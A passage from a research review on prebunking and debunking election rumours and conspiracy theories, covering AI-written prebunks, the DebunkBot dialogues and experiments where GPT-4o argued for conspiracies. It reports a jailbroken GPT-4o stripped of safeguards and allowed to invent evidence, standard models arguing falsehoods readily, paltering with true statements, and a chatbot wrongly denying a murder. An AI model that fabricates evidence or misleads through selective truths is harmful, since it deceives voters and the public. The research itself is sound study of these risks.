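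Newer experiments by supporters suggest that the answer depends on the lesson. In *Tune in to the prebunking network* (2025), Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested six short videos on more than 3,000 people. All six helped viewers detect the trick they covered, but only the videos on polarisation and the straw man fallacy improved discernment. A video on moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust honest content as well. Results for games are also uneven. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues got better results when players practised on examples and learned which answers were right. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three trials with 2,326 people, in which a game called Bad Vaxx improved players' ability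 to tell vaccine misinformation from other content. The game worked better when players took the role of a character who fights misinformation than one who spreads it.

A prebunk can also have very little effect on how people judge either false or true claims. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy made people 0.11 standard deviations better at recognising false arguments for delaying climate action and hardly changed how they judged true statements.

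The critics have therefore made a good case against the original Bad News game, but not against prebunking as a whole. The gains in discernment are probably real for some lessons and small for most. Even small effects matter more as campaigns grow. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) used 13 surveys with 19,735 people to test three videos about scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. There had been little evidence on whether such videos work against election misinformation, in different cultures or among people over 45. The videos had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. If a video made even one in a hundred of that many viewers distrust accurate news, it would mislead 1.2 million people.

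### How an AI wrote warnings about election rumours

The games and videos teach techniques, but an election office usually wants to counter a specific rumour quickly. This has required an expert who can state a false claim clearly enough for readers to recognise it but not so persuasively that they believe it. Mitchell Linegar and colleagues wanted to put this expertise into an LLM's instructions once, rather than repeat the work for every rumour. Linegar says in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that it took many attempts to get the model to weaken a claim without repeating it word for word.

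The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. They developed the prompt using a single rumour, that widespread voter fraud had changed election results, and people experienced in writing prebunks reviewed each version of the resulting article. The finished prompt began with a long explanation of the project and why it was safe. It then asked for an article with a forewarning, a weakened dose and a refutation, three parts that closely match McGuire's theory. The weakened dose was to be two or three sentences long, exaggerated and emotional, without real names or places. The refutation was to use plain language, put any real errors in proportion to the number of votes cast, and point out the tricks in the false story. The team also gave the model the finished voter-fraud article as an example to imitate.

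With this prompt, the model wrote articles against four more rumours: that voter rolls are full of ineligible people, that hackers changed results undetected, that shifts in the count after election night are a sign of fraud, and that certain voting methods or machines are used to rig elections.

The experiment ran in August 2024 with 4,293 registered American voters from the polling company YouGov. Participants first rated the election rumours and their confidence in the coming election. The team then randomly assigned each person to one of the five rumours and to the treatment or control group. The treatment group read the prebunk, and the control group read the unrelated article. Everyone then read a two- to three-minute article supporting their assigned rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. Participants answered the questions again straight afterwards, and 82% answered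 them once more in a second survey about a week later.

The table gives average belief in the assigned rumour on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Group | Before | After the Breitbart article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | 4.89 | 5.32 | +0.43 |
| AI-written prebunk | 4.85 | 4.78 | −0.07 |

The prebunk's effect is the difference between the two changes, −0.07 − 0.43 = −0.50, or half a point. About 86% of that is a rise in belief that the prebunk prevented, and the other 14% is a fall below where people started. Linegar and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention.

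The results for individual rumours fit this pattern. The article about voter rolls was the most persuasive, raising belief by 1.01 points in the control group but by only 0.05 among people who had read the prebunk. The article about shifting vote counts did not raise belief, so the prebunk against it had nothing to prevent and no detectable effect. The prebunk also protected people who were not strong believers. Among Democrats, belief rose by 0.70 points without it and by 0.15 with it. The effect was similar across parties, and the team found no sign of a backlash. But Republicans began at about 7.3, so the average Republican would still lean towards the rumour after a half-point shift.

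A week later the effect on the rumours was smaller but still statistically significant. The effect on confidence in the national election was weaker from the start. Confidence fell by 0.37 points in the control group and by 0.17 among people who had read a prebunk. A week later the team could no longer detect a difference, although Caltech's account of the study says the protection of election confidence was still measurable. Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts can counter a specific claim without changing a broader, more settled distrust of elections.

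The second survey did not expose anyone to a new falsehood, so it shows that part of the difference in belief lasted a week, but not that people stayed resistant for that long. Everyone in the treatment group encountered the rumour minutes after the warning, which is an unusually favourable interval. An office that sends its warning in September needs to know whether it will still work when the rumour arrives in November.

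### What the human reviewers added

Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that the AI-written articles were no less effective than those that received additional human review. If so, an election office could answer a new rumour within minutes. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Linegar and colleagues compared reviewed articles on some rumours with unreviewed articles on others. Any benefit of review is therefore mixed up with differences in how persuasive each rumour was. They also had not preregistered the comparison, and they tested each rumour on only a fifth of the participants.

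The experiment also did not compare the AI's articles with prebunks written by people or with the government's fact page, so it shows that an LLM can write a prebunk that works, but not that the LLM's prebunks are better than those alternatives.

An article can lower belief in a rumour and still contain mistakes, so effectiveness is a poor test of whether review is necessary. The voter-fraud article, on which the reviewers had worked hardest, reports that a recount of 2.1 million ballots in Maricopa County, Arizona, gained Joe Biden 99 votes and lost Donald Trump 261, and that these changes came to 0.0017% of the total. Those 360 votes are about 0.017% of the total, ten times as much. The error doesn't affect the argument, but a campaign to discredit the election office could use it.

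The article about voting machines has a subtler problem, which is that it refutes a much weaker story than the one participants read next. Its weakened dose is an invented whistleblower's claim that software secretly switched millions of votes, which it correctly calls false. The Breitbart article that followed concerned a real error in Antrim County, Michigan, where early results in 2020 wrongly gave Biden thousands of votes before officials corrected them. The prebunk says that isolated mistakes occur but never mentions Antrim. This comes close to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The mismatch follows from the prompt, which specified an exaggerated example without real places. Linegar and colleagues report that the prebunks improved belief in true facts about elections, but an office would also need to check that its readers still believed accurate reports of a malfunction.

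The team's conclusions have become more cautious. In an early version of the paper, the researchers promised a defence against false narratives "across all domains". The version published in *Royal Society Open Science* in August 2026 limits the claim to elections and leaves health and climate to future work, according to the abstract reprinted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*. The abstract also makes clear that the method saves human effort only after experts have finished the prompt. The researchers have released a public tool that drafts prebunks from trusted facts. According to Caltech, they are also working with state officials on chatbots that explain each state's election rules.

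Any such tool depends on a source of trusted facts. This one took its information from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which Scientific American reports has since disappeared from the agency's website. An LLM can write a new warning in seconds, but it can't investigate whether a machine in a particular county malfunctioned, so somebody still has to do that and publish the result.

### Is a chatbot better than an article?

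Conversations with an LLM worked better than written messages in the British experiments on policy issues, so a chatbot might also deliver a better prebunk. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants read an article prebunking rumours about voter fraud and voter rolls, while others discussed the same material with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The control groups read or chatted about other voting topics. Everyone then read two articles that promoted the rumours.

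The chatbot followed a script much more closely than the persuaders in the British experiments did. One AI agent interpreted each message and checked it for attempts to take control of the bot, another kept track of the script, and a third wrote the reply from the prebunking article and CISA's facts. People could ask questions or object, but the chatbot then steered them back to the script's next point.

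With both formats combined, the prebunk lowered belief in the rumours, relative to the control group, by 0.32 points out of 10 immediately and by 0.20 points when the team contacted participants again in the week after the election. This time, less than half of the initial effect came from a fall in belief in the treatment group, of about 0.13 points. The rest came from a rise of about 0.19 points in the control group.

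The team concludes that articles reduce belief in rumours about as much as chatbots do, but only 624 people were in the article groups, against 4,808 in the chatbot groups. The estimate for both formats together has a standard error of 0.054 points. In a sample of 624, the standard error would be roughly three times as large, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 points either side of the estimate, which is as large as the effect itself. The experiment makes it unlikely that a chatbot is several times more effective than an article, but either could easily be 50% more effective than the other. An election office that can afford only an article has no reason to think a chatbot would do much better. An article also avoids the problem of take-up, since more people will glance at a notice than start a conversation.

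Surprisingly, the prebunks also reduced belief in rumours that participants had not been warned about. People who had read about voter rolls became less inclined to believe claims about voter fraud, and vice versa. This effect was 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 after the election, larger than the effect on the rumours that the prebunk targeted. Linegar and colleagues interpret it as broader resistance to misinformation, like the protection McGuire found against arguments he had not covered. Another possibility, similar to the one that critics of Bad News raised, is that participants became reluctant to believe any report of an election problem. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by asking only about false rumours.

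Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the team again detected no effect at the second survey. By then Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence had risen sharply while Democrats' had fallen. This shift, which political scientists call the winner effect, was several times larger than the prebunk's effect and may have hidden any that remained.

### When the forewarning gets in the way

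All five of the AI's prebunks in the first experiment opened with the same sentence, "Politically motivated actors often attempt to manipulate public opinion about elections". This is the forewarning that inoculation theory calls for, but it may be the wrong way to begin. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with human-written messages, the last of which tested the forewarning separately.

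Their earlier experiments had shown that prebunks about election security work reasonably well. Before the 2022 American midterms, 71.8% of the control group accepted that Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 75.4% of people who read a prebunk and 76.1% of those who instead read statements by Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's fraud claims. Among Republicans, acceptance was 32.5% in the control group, 38.5% with the prebunk and 43.8% with the statements. The prebunk's effects lasted somewhat longer than those of the statements. In Brazil, after the 2022 presidential election, a prebunk raised the share of people confident in the result from 56.6% to 63.4%.

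In the third experiment, about 2,000 Americans read a prebunk that opened with a warning about misinformation, the same prebunk without the warning, or an unrelated text. Carey and colleagues then measured six attitudes about confidence in elections and the extent of fraud. The prebunk without the warning had a statistically significant effect on five of the six, while the version with the warning had no statistically significant effect on any. Both versions reduced belief in specific false statements.

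| Share who believed false statements about elections | Control | Prebunk with forewarning | Prebunk without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Republicans | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |

When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they found a reliable difference on only one of the six attitudes. Two effects of almost the same size can produce a significant result for one version and a non-significant result for the other. The evidence of harm is clearest among Republicans. The forewarning significantly weakened the effect on their false beliefs, although Carey and colleagues had not planned that analysis. They suspect that the warning reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom many Republicans regard as biased.

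If they are right, McGuire's analogy explains less than it seems to. People may resist an election rumour because they have learned something new about how officials protect the vote, rather than because a threat put them on guard. An election office could then explain how voting machines work without mentioning manipulation, which would also be less likely to spread general suspicion. Linegar and colleagues never varied the opening of their AI-written articles, so they can't tell whether it helped or hurt. They could easily test a version without it by deleting one part of the prompt.

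### How long the protection lasts

Most studies of prebunking measure its effect immediately after the lesson, when it is strongest. This was true of 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023).

Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises experiments with texts, videos and games in which Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people for longer. The effect of every type of lesson decayed exponentially, fastest in the first few days. The best predictor of lasting resistance was how much of the lesson people remembered, and boosters that refreshed this memory made the protection last longer. Motivation also helped, partly because motivated people learned more initially. One video still improved people's ability to spot manipulative content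 after 30 days without a booster, and a 30-second version worked as well as one of nearly two minutes.

The AI-written election prebunks may fade faster than that. In the second experiment by Linegar and colleagues, the effect on belief fell from 0.32 to 0.20 points between the two surveys, a loss of 38%. If it kept falling by 38% a week, only about 0.05 points would remain after four weeks. This is a rough guess, since both estimates are imprecise and an election took place between them. But it suggests that a single warning in September would do little against a rumour in November, and that an office should repeat a short version just before voting begins.

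## Does correcting a false belief afterwards work?

Some voters will miss an election office's warning no matter how often it is repeated, and others have believed for years that the voting machines are rigged. The office can reach these voters only by debunking the false claim afterwards. Until recently, many researchers expected a brief correction to do little to change the minds of committed believers.

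### What corrections achieved before chatbots

Psychologists usually study corrections by giving people a news report, retracting part of it and then asking questions about the event. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment in which people read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor store, and later that police no longer did. Most of them remembered the retraction. But when asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some answered that the robbers spoke an Aboriginal language, a detail that was not in the report. This is the continued influence effect, in which a falsehood keeps influencing people's reasoning after they learn it is false. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect occurs even when researchers warn people about it beforehand.

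Corrections can still reduce false beliefs despite this effect. Suppose a voter's belief in the vote-flipping rumour starts at 30 out of 100, rises to 60 after an alarming video, and falls to 45 after the voter reads how a miscalibrated screen works. The correction has removed half of the increase. Researchers call the 15 points removed the correction effect and the 15 points that remain the persistence effect.

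A widely cited meta-analysis made corrections of false claims about science look useless by averaging those two quantities. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies and reported in 2023 that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. But they had counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, so the voter in the example would have scored +15 and −15, an average of zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two and found a correction effect of 0.48 standard deviations and a persistence effect of 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that they had wanted to compare the effect of a correction with the false belief that remains after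 it, and had never suggested that corrections do nothing. They put the correction effect at 0.39 standard deviations, but also found signs that researchers tend not to publish failed corrections, so the real figure may be lower.

Results also depend on the subject. According to PsyPost, a 2018 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy, covering 65 studies and 23,604 people, found a moderate effect overall and a weaker one for politics than for health. The average is smaller for conspiracy theories. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports that Lukasz Stasielowicz pooled 56 samples with 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Interventions worked better when they checked specific details of a theory, such as dates and numbers, and when they offered another explanation for the event.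 Simmons warns against citing such averages because they combine studies of very different things, and Stasielowicz's results did vary widely. The averages still support the modest conclusion that a correction usually weakens a false belief but rarely eliminates it.

A correction can make matters worse, but this is too rare to justify an office staying silent. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. Repeating a myth while correcting it also seems to do no harm, according to *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.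 However, some interventions in Stasielowicz's review appeared to strengthen conspiracy beliefs.

More often, people accept a correction without changing their attitudes much. *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that corrections can debunk a claim but often have little impact on attitudes and intentions. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed Americans fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements during the 2016 campaign, his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. In an experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections weakened negative and positive falsehoods equally, but the negative ones had changed attitudes more to begin with, so some of their effect remained. An accusation like the one against James Talarico may therefore still make voters like a candidate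 less after they accept that somebody invented it.

### How DebunkBot argues with a believer

Conspiracy theories looked like the hardest case for correction. Many psychologists held that people believe them to satisfy a need for control, certainty or belonging, so evidence should make little difference. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) tested a simpler explanation, that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who share one may rely on different evidence. An LLM can respond to whatever evidence a person brings up, and the system the researchers used to do this has become known as DebunkBot.

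The participants were Americans from an online survey panel. Each first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. They then gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The person and the model exchanged messages three times, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A randomly chosen control group instead talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Afterwards, everyone rated their sentence again.

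In the first experiment, with 774 believers, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The difference was 12.3 points in a second experiment, which used a slightly different questionnaire. After the conversation, 27% of the treatment group in the first experiment rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which matter most to an election office, fell by 10.6 points.

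The effect in the first experiment was 1.15 standard deviations, far above the conventional threshold for a large effect. It was that large partly because the researchers excluded everyone who rated their theory below 50, which reduced the standard deviation of the ratings to about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25, the same fall would be an effect of 0.67. Believers typically start at about 80, so a 20% fall leaves the average participant at 64, still leaning towards the theory.

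More surprisingly, the team detected no rebound in belief when it contacted participants in the first experiment ten days and two months later. Most of the effect of the British policy conversations had gone by follow-up, but that follow-up came later, so the two results are not directly comparable. DebunkBot also had small effects on matters the conversation had not covered. Two months later, participants' average belief in 15 common conspiracy theories was still 2.5 points lower than at the start. In the second experiment, the conversation made people more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but it did not measurably reduce their intention to join protests supporting it. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked what participants did.

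The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims the AI made in a representative set of conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. The most persuasive models in the British experiments were far less accurate, but checking claims one by one would not catch paltering. DebunkBot did not measurably lower belief among the 1.2% of participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

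### Other beliefs, old and new

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested the method on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of two shootings, the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The table shows how much belief fell compared with people who had an unrelated conversation.

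| Belief | Fall (points out of 100) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Own conspiracy theory, first DebunkBot experiment | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Own conspiracy theory, second DebunkBot experiment | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theory | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| Theory about the Trump shooting | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Theory about the Kirk shooting | 7.5 | 0.37 |

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories. The figure comes from the *AI Trials Observatory*, a running review that Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released in November 2026. It is almost three times Stasielowicz's average for conspiracy interventions in general. But DebunkBot trials admit only believers, while some of the earlier studies gave their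 arguments to people who may never have held the belief, so their belief had less room to fall.

The method also works on election denial. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in 2020. The AI lowered their confidence in those claims, with no significant difference between arguments tailored to the person's information and arguments tailored to their values. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, perhaps partly because it had more room to fall.

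Rabb and colleagues added a comparison group that the original experiments lacked, in which participants had no conversation about their belief and only read that it was a dangerous conspiracy theory. This lowered belief by about four points, compared with 13 for the conversation. The conversation did not make participants as a whole view Jews more favourably, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

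Roughly five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again, and the researchers estimate that about half of the immediate effect on belief remained. The treatment group's average belief had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 straight afterwards, and had risen only to 70 by the follow-up. The effect shrank mostly because the control group's belief had also fallen, through regression to the mean. People selected for unusually high ratings tend to give less extreme ones the next time.

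Theories about a recent event are harder to correct, because DebunkBot relies on evidence and there is very little of it in the first days. Conversations about the shootings of Trump and Kirk had roughly half the usual effect, but they still beat a fact-checked list of 15 facts by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk. Since almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the AI used fewer facts than usual and more often urged people to wait for them. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were also less likely than the control groups to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations made no measurable difference to suspicions about a later church shooting in Michigan.

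The researchers told the AI to argue against conspiracy theories while investigators were still at work, and they acknowledge that an unfolding event could turn out to involve a real conspiracy. An election office would face the same risk on the morning after a scanner breaks down. If, before anyone had opened the scanner, the office's chatbot persuaded voters that nobody had tampered with it, the chatbot would be claiming more than the office knew. It could honestly argue only that there was no evidence of tampering so far.

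### Facts or rapport?

DebunkBot is patient, polite and tireless, and people may trust a machine to be neutral. Any of these could explain its success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
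| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only banning the AI from using facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, metaphors and appeals to the harm such beliefs do. Participants' explanations fit this result, since those who changed their minds most tended to mention facts and logic.

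The other differences in the table are too small to interpret. The experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least six or seven points, more than half of the full effect. So it shows that DebunkBot can state its aim openly and still work, but it doesn't rule out that openness reduces the effect by a fifth or even a third.

In a second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, some participants received a single message tailored to their beliefs instead of a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The message was an estimated 79% as effective as the conversation, with a plausible range from 58% to 100%. Tailoring may therefore matter more than dialogue, which would also explain why the untailored list of facts about the shootings did so poorly. A leaflet could not anticipate everything believers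 will bring up. In the antisemitism trial, 60% of the different claims that people made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one person each.

The single message has a practical advantage for an election office, because staff could read it before it went out, which isn't possible with a live chatbot. Voters could describe their worry in a web form and receive one reply.

A persuader can rely on evidence and still be dishonest. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that researchers have also used LLMs to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

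### Believers who resist, and people who never take part

Average effects can hide the people who resist persuasion. Wardle and colleagues read the published DebunkBot transcripts to study how participants resisted, and found that resistance was central among those most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the bot as gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others objected that it believed whatever official sources told it. Wardle and colleagues call this attribution of human failings to a machine "negative anthropomorphism" and argue that it can make an argument fail however good the evidence is. They also worry that a failed attempt may strengthen a resistant person's belief.

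The DebunkBot team's data partly support this. In the original experiments, belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 11. Across three experiments combined, the effect grew by about two points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with low trust, and Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the arguments worked when participants thought a human expert had written them. So belief falls less among invested or suspicious people, but it still falls on average. Nearly three quarters of the treatment group in the first experiment still rated their theory at 50 or above after talking to DebunkBot, and the transcripts help to explain why many people don't change their minds.

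Participants may only pretend to change their minds because they can guess what the researchers hope to see, which psychologists call a demand effect. This might account for about four points of the fall in belief, but hardly for all 13. Belief fell by only about four points when participants read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, or when an AI told them it was false without giving facts. A demand effect large enough to explain the results should have lowered ratings sharply in those cases too. Telling participants outright that the AI wanted to change their minds did not increase the effect either. Researchers can't remove the problem completely, because arguing with someone about a conspiracy theory reveals the purpose. Stasielowicz rated many studies in the field as at high risk of bias for this reason.

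The objection about who takes part is harder to answer. Researchers paid these participants, who had chosen to do surveys and were willing to write several sentences about their beliefs. Even so, 32 people in the Trump study abandoned the debunking conversation, while three abandoned the unrelated one in a group about half the size. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged, which keeps dropouts from inflating the estimate for people who start a conversation, but they didn't test the effect on people who would never start one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand conceded in the original paper that many entrenched believers are unlikely to seek out a chatbot. Rabb and colleagues add that some may see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

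### When the correction does harm

DebunkBot was almost perfectly accurate when checked, but the check covered mostly old theories that people have investigated for years. Using AI to correct new claims is riskier. In 34 conversations in the Kirk study, the AI told people that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because it had learned from text written before his death. An official chatbot that made this mistake would give conspiracy theorists new evidence.

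*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measured how such errors affect readers. Participants judged political headlines, some with a fact-check from an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks, unlike human ones, did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain, perhaps because they took doubt as partial support. People who chose to look at the AI's verdicts were also more likely to believe false headlines.

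Models have improved since then, but not evenly. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, runs a harder test. Since February 2026 it has put claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own findings, so the models can't copy them. It found multiple errors, including some models misidentifying where war footage came from and at least one accepting a fake council poster as official.

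An election office faces the harder kind of question, because its rumours are often only hours old. Telling the chatbot to admit uncertainty won't solve this, since the headline experiment suggests that a vague "unsure" can make a false claim more credible. It would be safer for the chatbot to give no verdict on a new claim until an official has checked it, and to tell voters what the office has established and when it will know more.

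Even accurate corrections may make people doubt true information. Emma Hoes and colleagues ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims but also made true information seem less credible.

DebunkBot might avoid this side effect because it argues against one particular theory rather than warning about falsehoods in general. The finding on real conspiracies such as MK Ultra supports this, but it comes from very few people. A better test would have participants rate ordinary true news stories before and after the conversation. For an election office, the most useful story to include would be an accurate report of a voting machine malfunction.

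### Correct the claim or discredit the source?

When a falsehood comes from an AI, defenders can also teach people in advance to distrust AI-written text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing et al., 2025) compared this with correcting the content afterwards. In two experiments with 1,223 people, participants read a misleading AI-written article. It influenced their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

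The advance warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them. A short disclaimer like those chatbots often display made no difference either. Debunking the article's content reduced its influence, but only the warning and the debunking together removed that influence entirely.

A general warning about AI would therefore be a poor substitute for answering the rumour itself. It could also make voters distrust the office's own chatbot.

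## Does the truth have an advantage when AI argues both sides?

An AI that can talk believers out of a conspiracy theory might also talk other people into one. If listeners find true arguments more convincing than false ones, a defender can expect to win an even contest. If they don't, the result depends mainly on which side reaches more people.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for belief and doubt. The researchers kept only those who rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued against the theory, as DebunkBot does, or to one that argued for it, which they call bunking. Participants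 could send up to ten messages, and a typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Using undecided people in both groups made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs.

### Bunking and debunking with GPT-4o

Study 1 used a jailbroken version of GPT-4o, which engineers had retrained to remove almost all of its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence whichever side it argued. Study 2 repeated the experiment with OpenAI's standard version, and Study 3 added a truth constraint. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

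| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jailbroken | 1,092 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | Standard | 814 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | Standard, with truth constraint | 818 | 5 | 11 |

In the first two studies, the difference between bunking and debunking was not statistically significant. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model argued for a conspiracy theory as readily as the jailbroken one.

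The researchers also had an AI with web access score the accuracy of the checkable claims that supported each persuader's side. In Study 1, 26.5% of the bunking claims were false by this measure, compared with 11.8% of the debunking claims. Participants still rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), thought it gave them more new information, and considered it no more biased than the debunking AI. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. The results were similar in Study 2. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the bunking AI agreed with them while the debunking AI contradicted them. An election office therefore couldn't rely on voters to notice a dishonest chatbot, and good user ratings would be poor evidence that its own chatbot was honest.

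None of the four experiments had a control group without persuasion, so the apparent tie between truth and falsehood assumes that beliefs would not have changed on their own. In Study 1, belief rose by 14 points after bunking and fell by 12 after debunking. Random assignment shows that the two AIs pushed beliefs about 26 points apart, but not how much of that gap each one caused. If belief would have fallen by two points anyway, bunking added 16 points and debunking removed 10. Any such change was probably small, since belief barely moved in the control group of the first DebunkBot experiment.

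Debunking did produce more very large changes. In Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of the bunking group, while small shifts were more common after bunking. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that bunking convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, whereas debunking convinced fewer people but led them to abandon it more fully. Part of the gap may exist because more participants had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The average starting point was about 55, and a 40-point fall is possible only from 40 or above, while a 40-point rise is possible only from 60 or below.

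### What a truth constraint changes

In Study 3, the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told the AI to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking lost more than half of its effect, while debunking lost almost none. Truth gained an advantage here because the instruction restricted the AI, not because listeners became better at spotting falsehoods.

The constraint worked partly by making the AI change sides. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it did not argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the AI had often begun to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI did argue for the theory, but it raised belief by only 64% as much as in Study 2. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the changes of side, but a rough calculation from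 their figures suggests that the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If the AI had always argued for the theory with 64% of its earlier effect, belief would have risen by about 8 points instead of 12, and the changes of side account for the further drop to 5.

The researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately and treat its results as exploratory. A hostile operator would also leave the instruction out. The constraint is more useful to an election office that wants to keep its own chatbot honest, or to an AI company that can build it into a model for every customer.

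### How true statements mislead

Bunking raised belief even with the constraint. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. The AI could mislead people without lying much, a practice known as paltering.

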